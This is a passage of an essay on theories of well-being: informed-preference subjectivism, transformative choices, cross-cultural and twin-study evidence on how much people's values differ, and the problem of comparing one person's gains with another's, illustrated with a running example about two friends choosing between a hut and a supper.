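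Harsanyi also excludes preferences that aren't really the person's own, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. An addict is harder to classify because he both wants the drug and wants to be rid of it. If he decides after careful thought that he would be better off without it, and seeks medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be his real preference, even if he keeps taking the drug.

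Well-informed people may still want different things. Most dying patients in severe pain presumably want to keep taking their painkillers. Sigmund Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. He knew what the drugs did and what the pain was like. A subjectivist can say that refusing them was good for Freud but would be terrible for most other people.

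Harsanyi grants that human beings have much the same basic desires, including comfort, security, health, freedom, friendship, knowledge and beauty. But people who share all these desires can still rank their options differently. They may want different jobs, or want the same job but differ on how much of their family life to give up for it. This is probably the strongest argument against universal preferences, because it holds even if the universalist is right that people share the same basic desires. Mara and Tomas may both want company and freedom, and still make opposite choices when they have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

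We don't know how much of this variation would remain if everyone were fully informed. Railton observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, so some differences in preference may come from differences in knowledge. But he doesn't assume that everyone has the same basic interests, because people's constitutions and circumstances also differ. Even if Mara and Tomas knew everything about the hut and about how they each react to silence, one would still find it restful and the other frightening.

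### The adviser who knows everything

Railton makes the idea of an informed preference more precise by imagining an ideal adviser. The adviser to a person, *A*, is *A+*, a version of *A* who has complete and vivid knowledge of *A*'s body, mind, history and circumstances, and who reasons faultlessly about means and ends. On Railton's account, *A*'s good is whatever *A+* would want *A* to want if *A+* were about to take *A*'s place.

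Lonnie is a dehydrated traveller who craves milk. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows how much Lonnie would dislike clear fluids but would still want him to drink them. Railton asks what the adviser wants *for Lonnie* because the adviser's own needs are different. For example, a guidebook would help Lonnie but not Lonnie-Plus, who already knows everything in it.

Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his tastes and the state of his stomach, and not because the adviser would want them for him. The same facts also explain what the adviser would want. This makes Railton a slightly awkward ally for subjectivists, though Sobel counts him as one.

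The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should want an adviser at all. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it noon by showing noon, a dying battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is unclear why anybody should improve the desires first, unless there is already a right answer for them to reach.

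Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. He compares informing her to carefully testing which ice cream she likes best. The testers may have her clean her palate between flavours, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't affect her judgment of the vanilla, but they don't need an opinion about which flavour ought to win. This answer works well for mistakes about the options, but less well for the rest of Harsanyi's formula, which requires "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Somebody has to decide whether that means being calm, sober or in love, which is difficult without some idea of which choices are good.

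### Whether one adviser could compare every life

Sobel (1994) had earlier called the ideal adviser approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

1. To rank all the lives open to Mara, her adviser has to know what each would be like for her.
2. Descriptions aren't enough, because some things can be learned only by living through them.
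3. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the later ones will feel different from how they would feel to someone who had known nothing else.
4. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge differently in each one, and nothing settles which judgment to trust.

Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. This choice determines which sensibilities a person will have, whereas choosing between two ice creams leaves her tastes unchanged. Rosati thinks an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

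Rosati also doubts that people have to care what such an adviser thinks. A tactless man may lack the empathy to feel how his remarks affect his friends. His adviser needs that empathy to understand his situation, and it may influence the advice. But the man could reasonably ask why he should be guided by somebody who cares about things he doesn't. Similarly, a man who hates chocolate needn't order it just because an imaginary version of himself would love it. Rosati concludes that there are nearly conclusive reasons to reject any theory that bases welfare on desire.

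Norlin thinks she has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser is confusing, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything. A subjectivist could ask instead what Mara would want if she knew all that *she* is capable of knowing. Others reply that the adviser's ranking doesn't have to be perfect. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern summarises, suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough result, as people do with ice cream. Railton allows that several lives might tie for best.

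These replies seem good enough for Lena, who only has to compare a hut with a house, not every life Mara could lead. But if the adviser doesn't know everything, somebody has to decide how much she should know, because her verdict may change with each new fact.

Another difficulty Rosati raises is that people's ideals about what sort of person to be may conflict with their current motives. A jealous man may want to become generous, and an adviser who takes his jealousy as given would miss this. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that the man's ideal is itself one of his motives, so the adviser can take it into account. This is plausible if he already has the ideal, but it doesn't help with someone who would acquire it only by changing.

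### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul says an experience can transform someone by teaching them something they couldn't have learned otherwise, as the first taste of a strange fruit does, or by changing what they care about most. Having a child often does both. In Paul's most famous example, a person gets the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have become vampires say they love it, but they can't explain to a human what it is like, and they now have a vampire's preferences.

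According to standard decision theory, the chooser should give each outcome a value, multiply it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that she can't honestly assign these values, because she doesn't know what the new life would be like for her. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to base them on what she cares about now or what she would care about afterwards.

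Suppose Tomas considers taking the hut himself. He rates his present life at 7 out of 10 and a winter alone at 3. If he went, he would come to love silence, and would then rate the winter at 8 and his old life at 4. Whether he stays or goes, he will be glad of his choice. Both Tomas and an outsider who wants to follow his standards could therefore use either the standards he has now or the ones he would have if he went.

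Critics have offered several replies. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Someone thinking of having a child, for example, can ask parents who resemble her. This is a reasonable answer to the first problem, and people rely on such evidence when they agree to surgery. It doesn't answer the second, because those parents' preferences have already changed.

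Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving some weight to the values a person has at different times. If Tomas stays, his earlier and later selves both rate his life at 7. If he goes, they rate it at 3 and 8. With equal weights, going scores 5.5, so he should stay. Going would score higher than staying only if his later self had more than four fifths of the weight. The method depends on these weights, and there is no obvious way to set them. It also assumes that a 7 means the same to both selves.

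Harsanyi avoids weights by counting only a person's present informed preferences. He describes a very lonely man who sets out to make friends for selfish reasons, and tries to care about them for their own sake because he realises this would make his life better. The man's present preferences already favour the change. But Tomas's present preferences don't, and it seems a little arbitrary to count years of later contentment only as far as he cares about them now.

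Paul suggests that people should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Some people may decide to have children this way, but the question gives little guidance to anyone who is equally curious about both lives. A subjectivist could also accept that in such cases neither choice is better for the person. This seems the most honest reply, and it weakens subjectivism less than it might appear to, since most choices change people far less.

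### Lists of goods

On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, so Tomas would have a standard that stays the same when he changes. According to Fanciullo, a typical list contains life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, rational activity, religion and happiness. People can combine these goods in different ways, so they needn't all live alike. But on such a theory, Mara loses something if she has no friends, even if she has thought about it carefully and doesn't miss them.

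The philosopher Tim Scanlon argues that people want friends because they understand that friendship is good, so the desire can't be what makes it good. Harsanyi thinks this leaves the goodness unexplained. He imagines solitary creatures who have no desire for social contact and can't enjoy one another's company. They might see that allies are useful, but friendship would have no value for them in itself. He argues that friendship is good for human beings because of what human beings are like.

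Scanlon could accept that about Harsanyi's creatures and say that his list is only for human beings. But if a few human beings are nearly as solitary as the creatures, the list will be wrong about those people unless he can say what they lose.

Subjectivists face the opposite difficulty, because people may want trivial or repulsive things. Railton accepts that some people might be made so that they can't flourish without something unpleasant. He would rather call a cruel aim morally bad, or a philistine one aesthetically worthless, than deny that it could be part of someone's good. His position is consistent, but many readers will feel that a life of petty cruelty is also worse for the person who lives it.

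Fletcher's list of goods can bring the two sides closer together. It consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and he chose goods that a person can't have without some favourable attitude. Friendship, for example, requires caring about someone. The list therefore satisfies Railton's requirement without making anything good merely because someone wants it. On this view, Mara would still gain from having a friend, but only if she would care about the friend.

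### One moral rule, many goods

A subjectivist about welfare can still be a moral objectivist. Lena's principle of doing what makes each person's life go well could apply to everyone everywhere, even if what is good for each person depends on that person's attitudes.

Harsanyi's moral theory gives equal weight to everybody's interests and defines those interests by each person's informed preferences. It also requires comparing one person's gains with another's, which many economists thought impossible. One of his axioms is that if at least one person prefers *A* to *B* and nobody prefers *B*, then *A* is morally better. The axiom applies to every society, without reference to any particular good.

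Harsanyi, however, gives no moral weight to preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they survive full information. On his view, goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. A sadist who gets what he most wants may therefore be better off by the subjectivist's measure, but this doesn't count in favour of what he did.

Harsanyi also thinks he can prove only conditional conclusions, about what people should do *if* they want to serve common human interests rationally. He doesn't claim that reason can force anyone to accept his theory. An objectivist would want to drop the "if", which would take a further argument. A relativist could keep it and say that only people whose standards include respect for each person's own good are bound by it.

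## How much people differ in needs and values

Most of the positions so far depend partly on facts about how much people differ. Universalists about needs expect people everywhere to suffer from the same deprivations. Relativists usually start from deep moral differences between groups, and Nietzsche started from differences between kinds of people. Subjectivists depend less on these facts, because they would ask Mara what she wants even if everybody wanted the same thing.

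Researchers have collected a lot of evidence on these differences, but they have measured several things, including preferences, broad values, moral rules and temperament, and people can differ in one of these while being similar in another.

### Compatriots and strangers

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries through the polling company Gallup. Each country's sample was representative and usually included about 1,000 people. The survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment).

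To measure attitudes to risk, interviewers asked people to choose between a sure sum of money and an even chance of a fixed prize or nothing. Anyone who chose the gamble was offered a higher sure sum in the next question, and anyone who chose the sure sum was offered a lower one. After five questions, the researchers knew roughly what the gamble was worth to that person. They used imaginary money, scaled to household incomes in each country. People also rated their own willingness to take risks. The researchers had picked these questions from a longer list because they best predicted what people did in experiments with real stakes.

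The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks are all in Africa or the Middle East. For each of the six preferences, about four fifths of pairs of countries differ by a statistically significant amount, though with samples this large, even a small difference can be significant. Differences between country averages account for only 13.5 percent of the total variation in patience. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

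That percentage is hard to picture because variance is in squared units. If we draw two people at random from the whole sample, the squared gap between them is on average twice the total variance. If we draw both from the same country, it is on average twice the variance within countries, which is 86.5 percent as much. The square root of 0.865 is about 0.93, so the typical gap in patience between two people from the same country is about 93 percent of the typical gap between two people from anywhere in the sample.

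The same calculation works for the other preferences. The last column of this table shows the results if half of the measured variation among individuals is noise.

| Preference | Share of variation between countries | Gap between compatriots, as a share of the gap between any two people | The same, if half the variation is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 93% | 85% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 94% | 87% |
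| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 94% | 87% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 95% | 91% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 96% | 91% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 96% | 93% |

The same person may answer differently next month. Most of this noise cancels out in the average of a thousand answers, but it stays in each individual's score, so compatriots look more different than they are. Falk and colleagues report that when people answer such questions twice, the two sets of answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.5, half the variation is noise and each country share doubles. They also consider a very low correlation of 0.33, which would triple the shares and reduce the figure for patience to about 77 percent. The 93 percent is therefore too high, and a figure in the high eighties is probably closer.

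Even the largest regional differences leave a lot of overlap. On average, people in the United States, Canada and Australia score 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean for patience, and South Americans score 0.21 below it. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen South American will be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the other three countries about one time in four.

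So Lena would learn little about Mara's taste for risk from Mara's nationality. Knowing her sex, age and self-rated skill at maths wouldn't add much, since all four together account for only about 17 percent of the variation in risk taking. Women are less willing than men to take risks in 95 percent of the countries, but the average difference is less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

These results favour a subjectivist, who would ask people what they want, over anyone who infers it from their group. They also count against Herskovits's stronger claims about culture and personality. But they don't show that culture has little influence. If parents in every country taught their children patience equally well, culture would have a large effect on patience, but none of it would show up as a difference between countries.

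The shares also don't measure how much people differ in absolute terms. The researchers put each preference on a scale with a standard deviation of one across the whole sample, and the shares would be the same even if everyone on earth were nearly identical. Behaviour is better evidence that the differences matter. More patient people are more likely to save, and people who are more willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke.

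A moral relativist can accept every number in the table, because none of them measures a moral code. For example, the people in a village may be impatient and still all agree that debtors must pay on time.

### Religion and sex vary more than money

The six preferences in Falk's survey leave out most of what communities disagree about. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025), Palikot, Haas and Krys analysed answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries on 243 variables. They estimated how much of the variation in each variable lay between groups, grouping people separately by country, wider cultural zone, region and residential area.

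Cultures differed significantly in religious values, sexuality, social capital and beliefs about out-groups. They differed less in economic values, views of science and technology, the qualities people want in children, and membership of organisations.

There is no single answer to how much of a person's outlook is cultural, because any average depends on which questions researchers ask. Suppose groups account for 30 percent of the variation in answers about religion and 5 percent of the variation in answers about the economy. A questionnaire with equal numbers of religious and economic questions would give an average of 17.5 percent. One with nine economic questions for every religious question would give 7.5 percent for the same people.

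This supports relativism more than Falk's survey does. Moral codes contain many rules about what God requires, who may have sex with whom, and how to treat outsiders, and groups differ most in these areas. An objectivist can still reply that some of the differences come from disagreements about facts.

Relativists also need the members of a group to have something in common, and that isn't guaranteed even if differences between groups account for a larger share of the variance. At my invented figure of 30 percent, the typical gap between two members of the same group would still be about 84 percent of the gap between any two people. Relativists can answer that a group's code is something its members recognise and enforce, whatever each privately thinks. That seems reasonable, but it makes a survey of private opinions poor evidence about codes, even when the results support relativism.

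### A ranking that most countries share

Psychologists usually define values as broad goals that guide a person across many situations, as *Human Values Across the Lifespan* explains. The most widely used model, by Shalom Schwartz, distinguishes ten basic values. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how different nations rank these values on average. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54.

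The rankings were surprisingly similar:

- Near the top were benevolence (care for the people close to you), self-direction, and what Schwartz calls universalism (concern for everybody's welfare, which has nothing to do with universalism about needs).
- Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism came in the middle.
- Power, tradition and stimulation came last.

In 83 percent of the samples, the average ranking of values correlated at 0.8 or more with the ranking for all cultures together. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that the same hierarchy had already formed among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, but five of the six countries studied were European or North American and the sixth was New Zealand.

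Countries can share the same average ranking of values even when many individuals disagree with it. Suppose that in every country 60 percent of people rate self-direction two points above stimulation, and the other 40 percent rate it two points below. Self-direction then averages 0.4 points higher in every country, so the national rankings agree, but two in five people have the opposite priorities. Mara could easily be one of them. If Lena advised her according to the world ranking, she would treat stimulation as one of the least important things in Mara's life.

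Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, looked more directly at whether individuals agree about values. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. They also ruled out that the result was an artefact of people in different countries using rating scales differently or comparing themselves with different reference groups.

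People nearly everywhere largely agreed that values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important. Only conformity showed the pattern that Fischer and Schwartz would expect if a culture were a shared system of meaning. That is rather narrow support for the idea that each society has its own set of values. Differences over conformity could still matter a lot in practice, because a community that values it highly will presumably put more pressure on its members to follow its other rules. Lena's colleague might want the same things for her daughter as Lena would, and disagree with Lena mainly about how much a daughter should defer to her family.

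The consensus supports universalism less than it seems to, because people can agree that self-direction is important and still disagree about whether it includes choosing a husband. People also don't always need what they value. Nearly everyone could value wealth, for example, even if nobody were seriously harmed by not being rich.

### Whether meeting the same needs helps everywhere

To test whether people everywhere share the same needs, researchers have to compare people whose needs are met with people whose needs aren't. Louis Tay and Ed Diener did this in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup surveys from 123 countries. They looked at basic needs such as food and shelter, and at safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every region of the world, people whose needs were more fully met tended to report higher well-being.

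Meeting basic needs such as food and shelter was most closely linked to how people evaluated their lives as a whole, whereas having social support and respect was most closely linked to positive feelings. People also evaluated their lives more highly when others in their society had their needs met, even after accounting for how well their own needs were met.

This is probably the best survey evidence for universalism, because it links the needs on the list to how people's lives go, not just to what they say is important. It is also a problem for relativists who think what counts as a good life depends entirely on local standards. But cheerful people may notice more support and respect than gloomy people in the same situation, which would produce a correlation with well-being even if support and respect didn't improve it. Low reported well-being also isn't the kind of harm Doyal and Gough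 had in mind.

A correlation can also hold in every region without holding for every person. Social support could make most people happier in all 123 countries and do very little for a few people in each. The evidence gives Lena good reason to suspect that Mara needs somebody she can rely on, but not to assume that Mara needs company at dinner.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tried to find out from anthropologists' writings which moral rules societies have, a question none of the surveys above settles. They think morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to identify seven types of behaviour that they expected people everywhere to regard as good: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources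 and respecting property.

They searched an archive of ethnographies for 60 societies, chosen to represent all the main regions of the world, and found 3,460 relevant paragraphs. Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs these two had marked as relevant. After the three discussed their disagreements, 962 moral judgments remained, of which 961 were positive.

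The exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. This is only a partial exception, because seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk show them approving of respect for property.

The result is impressive, but it partly reflects how the researchers designed the test. Their examples of helping family include "being a loving mother", and it would be astonishing to find a society that condemned that. They also counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" in an ethnography as approval. The three coders initially agreed only moderately, and poorly on dividing resources, although they never disagreed about whether a judgment was positive or negative. The researchers found no society in the sample that condemned any of the seven behaviours, but they can't say that every society endorsed them all, because on average they found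 evidence for between four and five per society.

Curry and colleagues conclude that the more extreme versions of moral relativism have no support. That seems right for descriptive relativism. Benedict described societies as pursuing quite different ends, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of 60 societies condemned helping relatives or returning favours.

The study's findings are less of a problem for moderate relativists such as Wong and Copp, who already expected moralities to overlap. For Wong, the important differences are in how societies rank shared values, which the study wasn't designed to measure. It did find 18 further passages in which some of the seven values conflicted. Nine were conflicts between family and group, and two were between helping family and being brave. Those two are roughly like the conflict between Mara's parents and her hut.

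People can also agree that a type of behaviour is good but disagree about who should benefit from it. The codebook counts going to war for one's group as helping the group, and taking revenge as reciprocity. Two villages that attack each other may therefore have the same morality by this measure.

Agreement also does not show that the shared rules are correct. An objectivist who cites Curry's study as proof of moral truth makes the same mistake as a relativist who thinks disagreement proves there isn't any. Most readers will readily accept that people everywhere admire courage, but they may be less willing to accept that deference to superiors is a virtue because nobody in the sample objected to it.

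### What twins add

If most variation in preferences lies within countries, Nietzsche would have attributed it to differences in people's bodies and drives. Twin studies can partly test this explanation. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra similarity between identical twins should come from their genes.

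*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* gives results for 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs. For cooperativeness, the correlation was 0.59 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. The simplest calculation runs as follows:

1. Fraternal twins share half as much genetic variation as identical twins, so the difference of 0.19 represents half the genetic effect. Doubling it gives 0.38.
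2. Identical twins are alike because of their genes and their shared upbringing. Subtracting 0.38 from 0.59 leaves 0.21 for upbringing.
3. The remaining 0.41 is whatever makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends, accidents and errors of measurement.

For novelty seeking, which is closer to Mara's taste for risk, the estimates were 0.44 for genes, zero for shared upbringing and 0.56 for everything else. Results for young adults are similar. *The winding roads to adulthood* puts the genetic share at 0.50 for general risk taking and 0.53 for environmental concern, which is closer to a value than to a temperament. However, the average across all the traits and outcomes it covers is only 0.34.

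Some direct evidence also links temperament to values. Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, calculated a score for each participant from many genetic variants associated with neuroticism. The score's association with each value rose and fell smoothly around the circle, as one would expect if a tendency to worry drew people towards some values and away from the opposite ones. The researchers add that earlier twin studies found shared genetic influences on values and personality.

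This gives modest support to Nietzsche's idea that values grow out of a person's constitution. It doesn't support Leiter's Doctrine of Types, because these traits vary by degrees and the studies didn't have to sort people into types. The genetic share is how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences in one population at one time. It would change if upbringing became more or less equal, so it doesn't measure how fixed the trait is.

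Twin studies can't settle how much culture matters either. All the twins in the Swedish study were growing up in Sweden, so the results can't show effects that Swedish culture has on everyone. Moral attitudes also may not follow the pattern for temperament. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern with leaving a legacy, notes that shared upbringing usually has only a modest effect on adult traits, but mentions attitudes as a likely exception. A relativist could reasonably expect this, since families and communities put more effort into teaching children what is right than into shaping their temperament, such as whether they enjoy heights.

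Identical twins in the Swedish study had a correlation of 0.45 for novelty seeking. The same calculation used for compatriots gives √(1 − 0.45), or about 0.74, so the twins typically differed about three quarters as much as two people picked at random from the sample, even though they shared genes, parents and a country. Some of that difference is measurement error, but if Mara had an identical twin, Lena would still have to ask the twin whether she wanted a winter in the mountains.

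## Whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's

Suppose Lena does ask, and Mara and Tomas both answer honestly and know what they are choosing. Her budget will now pay for one thing they could share: a mountain hut, a weekly supper or a choir. She could also leave the money unspent. Mara wants the hut most and Tomas wants the supper. To do what makes people's lives go well, Lena has to know whether Mara would gain more than Tomas would lose if they got the hut instead of the supper.

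People often compare how much different people would gain from something. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Economists once used such comparisons to defend policies. Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou argued that each extra pound does a person less good the richer that person already is, so total welfare rises when money goes to the poor. John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, calls this a bad argument because the premise is about one person getting richer, while the conclusion is about different people. The conclusion follows only if the same wealth does everybody the same amount of good, and the economist Francis Edgeworth had already suggested that some people are more "susceptible" to wealth than others.

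Lionel Robbins attacked arguments that weigh one person's gain against another's in his 1932 essay on the nature of economic science. An economist can observe that a customer prefers tea to coffee, but can't tell from two customers' behavior whether one enjoys tea more than the other. Introspection doesn't help, because people can examine only their own minds. Robbins concluded that such comparisons were value judgments, which economists shouldn't present as science.

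If Lena stops comparing one friend's gains with another's, she can still reject some options. Tomas likes the hut and the choir equally, and Mara much prefers the hut, so the hut is better than the choir. But Lena can't choose between the hut and the supper, because one of her friends loses either way. Some economists tried to go further by asking whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that this test amounts to assuming that an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good, however rich they are, when Mara might outbid Tomas merely because she has more money.

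### What choices reveal

Economists often measure the strength of a person's preferences by the gambles that person would accept. Suppose Mara is indifferent between the supper for certain and a 40 percent chance of the hut, with nothing otherwise. If getting nothing scores 0 and the hut scores 10, the supper must score 4, because 40 percent of 10 is 4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, a set of numbers like this, called a utility function, will represent them.

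| | Hut | Supper | Nothing | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomas | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 13 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

The hut comes out ahead, 13 to 11. But we chose the 10, and 100 would have done just as well if we had also scored the supper at 40. If *u* is a correct utility function for a person, so is *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that the zero and the size of the unit mean nothing on such a scale, but ratios between differences do. Tomas's step from the hut to the supper is 4/3 as large as his step from nothing to the hut, however we rescale his numbers.

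The constant *b* doesn't affect how the options compare. If Lena added 100 to all of Tomas's numbers, every total would rise by 100 and the hut would still lead by two. The factor *a* can change which option leads. If she doubles Tomas's numbers to 6, 14, 0 and 6, they still represent exactly the same preferences, but the supper now leads by 18 to 16.

With the hut instead of the supper, Mara gains 6 of her units and Tomas loses 4 of his. If one of his units is worth *k* of hers, the hut is better when 4*k* is less than 6, so when *k* is less than 1.5. Even if Mara and Tomas revealed their preferences among every possible gamble, Lena couldn't work out *k*.

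Harsanyi distinguishes comparisons of differences, such as Mara's gain against Tomas's loss, from comparisons of levels, such as whether Mara is worse off than Tomas to begin with. A utilitarian wants the largest total and so needs only differences. If Lena instead follows the philosopher John Rawls and puts the worst-off person first, she needs levels, and the constant *b* matters too. Harsanyi also shows that two matching levels would be enough to compare differences. If Lena somehow knew that Mara and Tomas would be equally well off with nothing, and that Mara with the hut would be exactly as well off as Tomas with the supper, then 10 of Mara's units would equal 7 of his, and *k* would be about 1.43.

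All this assumes that utility measures welfare even within one life, which many economists and philosophers deny. Mara enjoys risk, and perhaps that is the only reason she accepts the 40 percent gamble, when the supper would actually do her half as much good as the hut. Her real gain from the hut would then be 5 instead of 6. Broome thinks economists overlooked this possibility partly because they used the word "utility" both for a person's good and for a number that represents preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, is more sympathetic to the economists. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably had no precise quantitative meaning, so Harsanyi was entitled to give them one. That may well be right, but it settles only what a unit means within one person's life, and Lena has to compare gains between two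 people.

### Two ways to put people on one scale

Lena could try to get *k* from the numbers themselves. Greaves and Lederman call this kind of approach "structuralist", because it compares people using only the structure of their preferences.

One method gives everyone's scores the same range. Lena sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, and scales the others in proportion. Mara's scores become 1, 0.4, 0 and 0, and Tomas's become 0.43, 1, 0 and 0.43. The hut has the highest total, with 1.43 against 1.40 for the runner-up.

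Another method rescales each person's numbers so that everyone's have the same variance across all the options. The standard deviation of Mara's four numbers is about 4.09 and that of Tomas's is about 2.49. When Lena divides by these, the hut gets 2.44 + 1.21 = 3.65 and the supper gets 0.98 + 2.81 = 3.79, so the supper wins. The range method implies that *k* is about 1.43 and the variance method that it is about 1.65, which are on opposite sides of 1.5.

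Both results depend on options that nobody is going to choose. If the choir closes and Lena repeats the variance calculation with the remaining three options, the hut wins by 3.48 to 3.41. Removing the choir doesn't change the result of the range method, but adding a new best or worst option can. Suppose somebody adds a dance class that Mara rates at −1, slightly worse than nothing, and Tomas rates between his best and worst options. Mara's range grows to 11, her gain from the hut becomes a smaller share of it, and the supper wins by 1.45 to 1.43. Mara's dislike of dancing seems a poor reason for her to lose the hut.

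A starker case is a choice between morphine for a man in agony and a concert ticket for a woman who would mildly enjoy the music, where neither cares what the other gets. Both methods result in a tie, because each person has one good option and one bad one, and the methods treat the gap between them as equal for both people.

A defender could reply that the list was too short. If it included every life that the man and the woman could lead, the morphine would probably cover a larger share of his range than the ticket covers of hers. This helps, but it assumes that the best and worst possible lives are equally far apart for everybody, and Edgeworth's point about susceptibility was that they may not be. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes Richard Bradley's proposal to put zero at whatever leaves a person indifferent instead of at their worst option.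 That zero is more natural, but it still doesn't fix the size of the unit.

The methods are easier to defend as rules of fairness. The range method gives each person the same maximum influence over the result, and the variance method gives each person about the same influence over the list as a whole. Lena could reasonably decide that Mara and Tomas deserve an equal say in one of these senses, but she would then have decided how to share power between them and still wouldn't know who would gain more. Anyone who combines people's preferences has to make a similar decision, including developers who train AI models on them. Because no fact about Mara's or Tomas's preferences favours one method over the other, choosing between the methods is a value judgment of the kind Robbins had in mind.

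### Being Mara with the hut

Harsanyi tried to base the comparison on preferences about being one person or another. Lena can ask herself whether she would rather be Mara, with the hut and Mara's love of silence, or Tomas, with the supper and his love of company. Economists call these extended preferences because they cover who a person is and what that person wants. If Lena can rank such lives, and gambles between them, her ranking puts Mara and Tomas on one scale.

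Greaves and Lederman answer the objection that it makes no sense to prefer being someone else, since Mara, for example, can't be Tomas and knows it. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who is in a supermarket and notices that a shopper is spilling sugar. He straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the shopper. So beliefs about who one is differ from beliefs about what is happening in the world, and Greaves and Lederman see no reason why preferences should not differ in the same way. People can also want something to be true when they know it is false, as a sick person can want to be well. This seems a good defence of the idea that people have extended preferences.

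Harsanyi also needed people to agree in their extended preferences, since otherwise Lena's scale would reflect only her own preferences. He argued that they would. If Mara and Tomas want different things, something in their genes or upbringing must explain the difference. We can include those causes in the description of each life, so that the choice is between being Mara, with everything that made her love solitude, and being Tomas, with everything that made him love company. Harsanyi thought the same psychological laws apply to everybody, so a single function could give the utility that anyone would get from any position.

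Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows the error in this argument. Suppose a person gives comfort a percentage weight equal to their age and gives excitement the rest. At age *t*, with comfort *c* and excitement *e*, the person's utility is (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*. If the person has more comfort than excitement, this number rises with age, but it doesn't follow that the person likes getting older. Dividing the formula by *t*/100 gives log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*, which represents the same preferences at every age but falls as the person gets older (as long as *e* is more than 1). Age explains the person's preferences, but the formula doesn't show whether they prefer one age to another. Similarly, a universal law that predicts from their upbringings what Mara and Tomas each want doesn't rank being Mara against being Tomas.

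Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with an adviser's tastes, because he now values contributing to knowledge, though he knows he wouldn't if he were an adviser. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference, and sees no reason to think either of them is irrational or badly informed. Mara and Tomas probably disagree in the same way about whose life would be better to have.

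### Three ways to combine the disagreement

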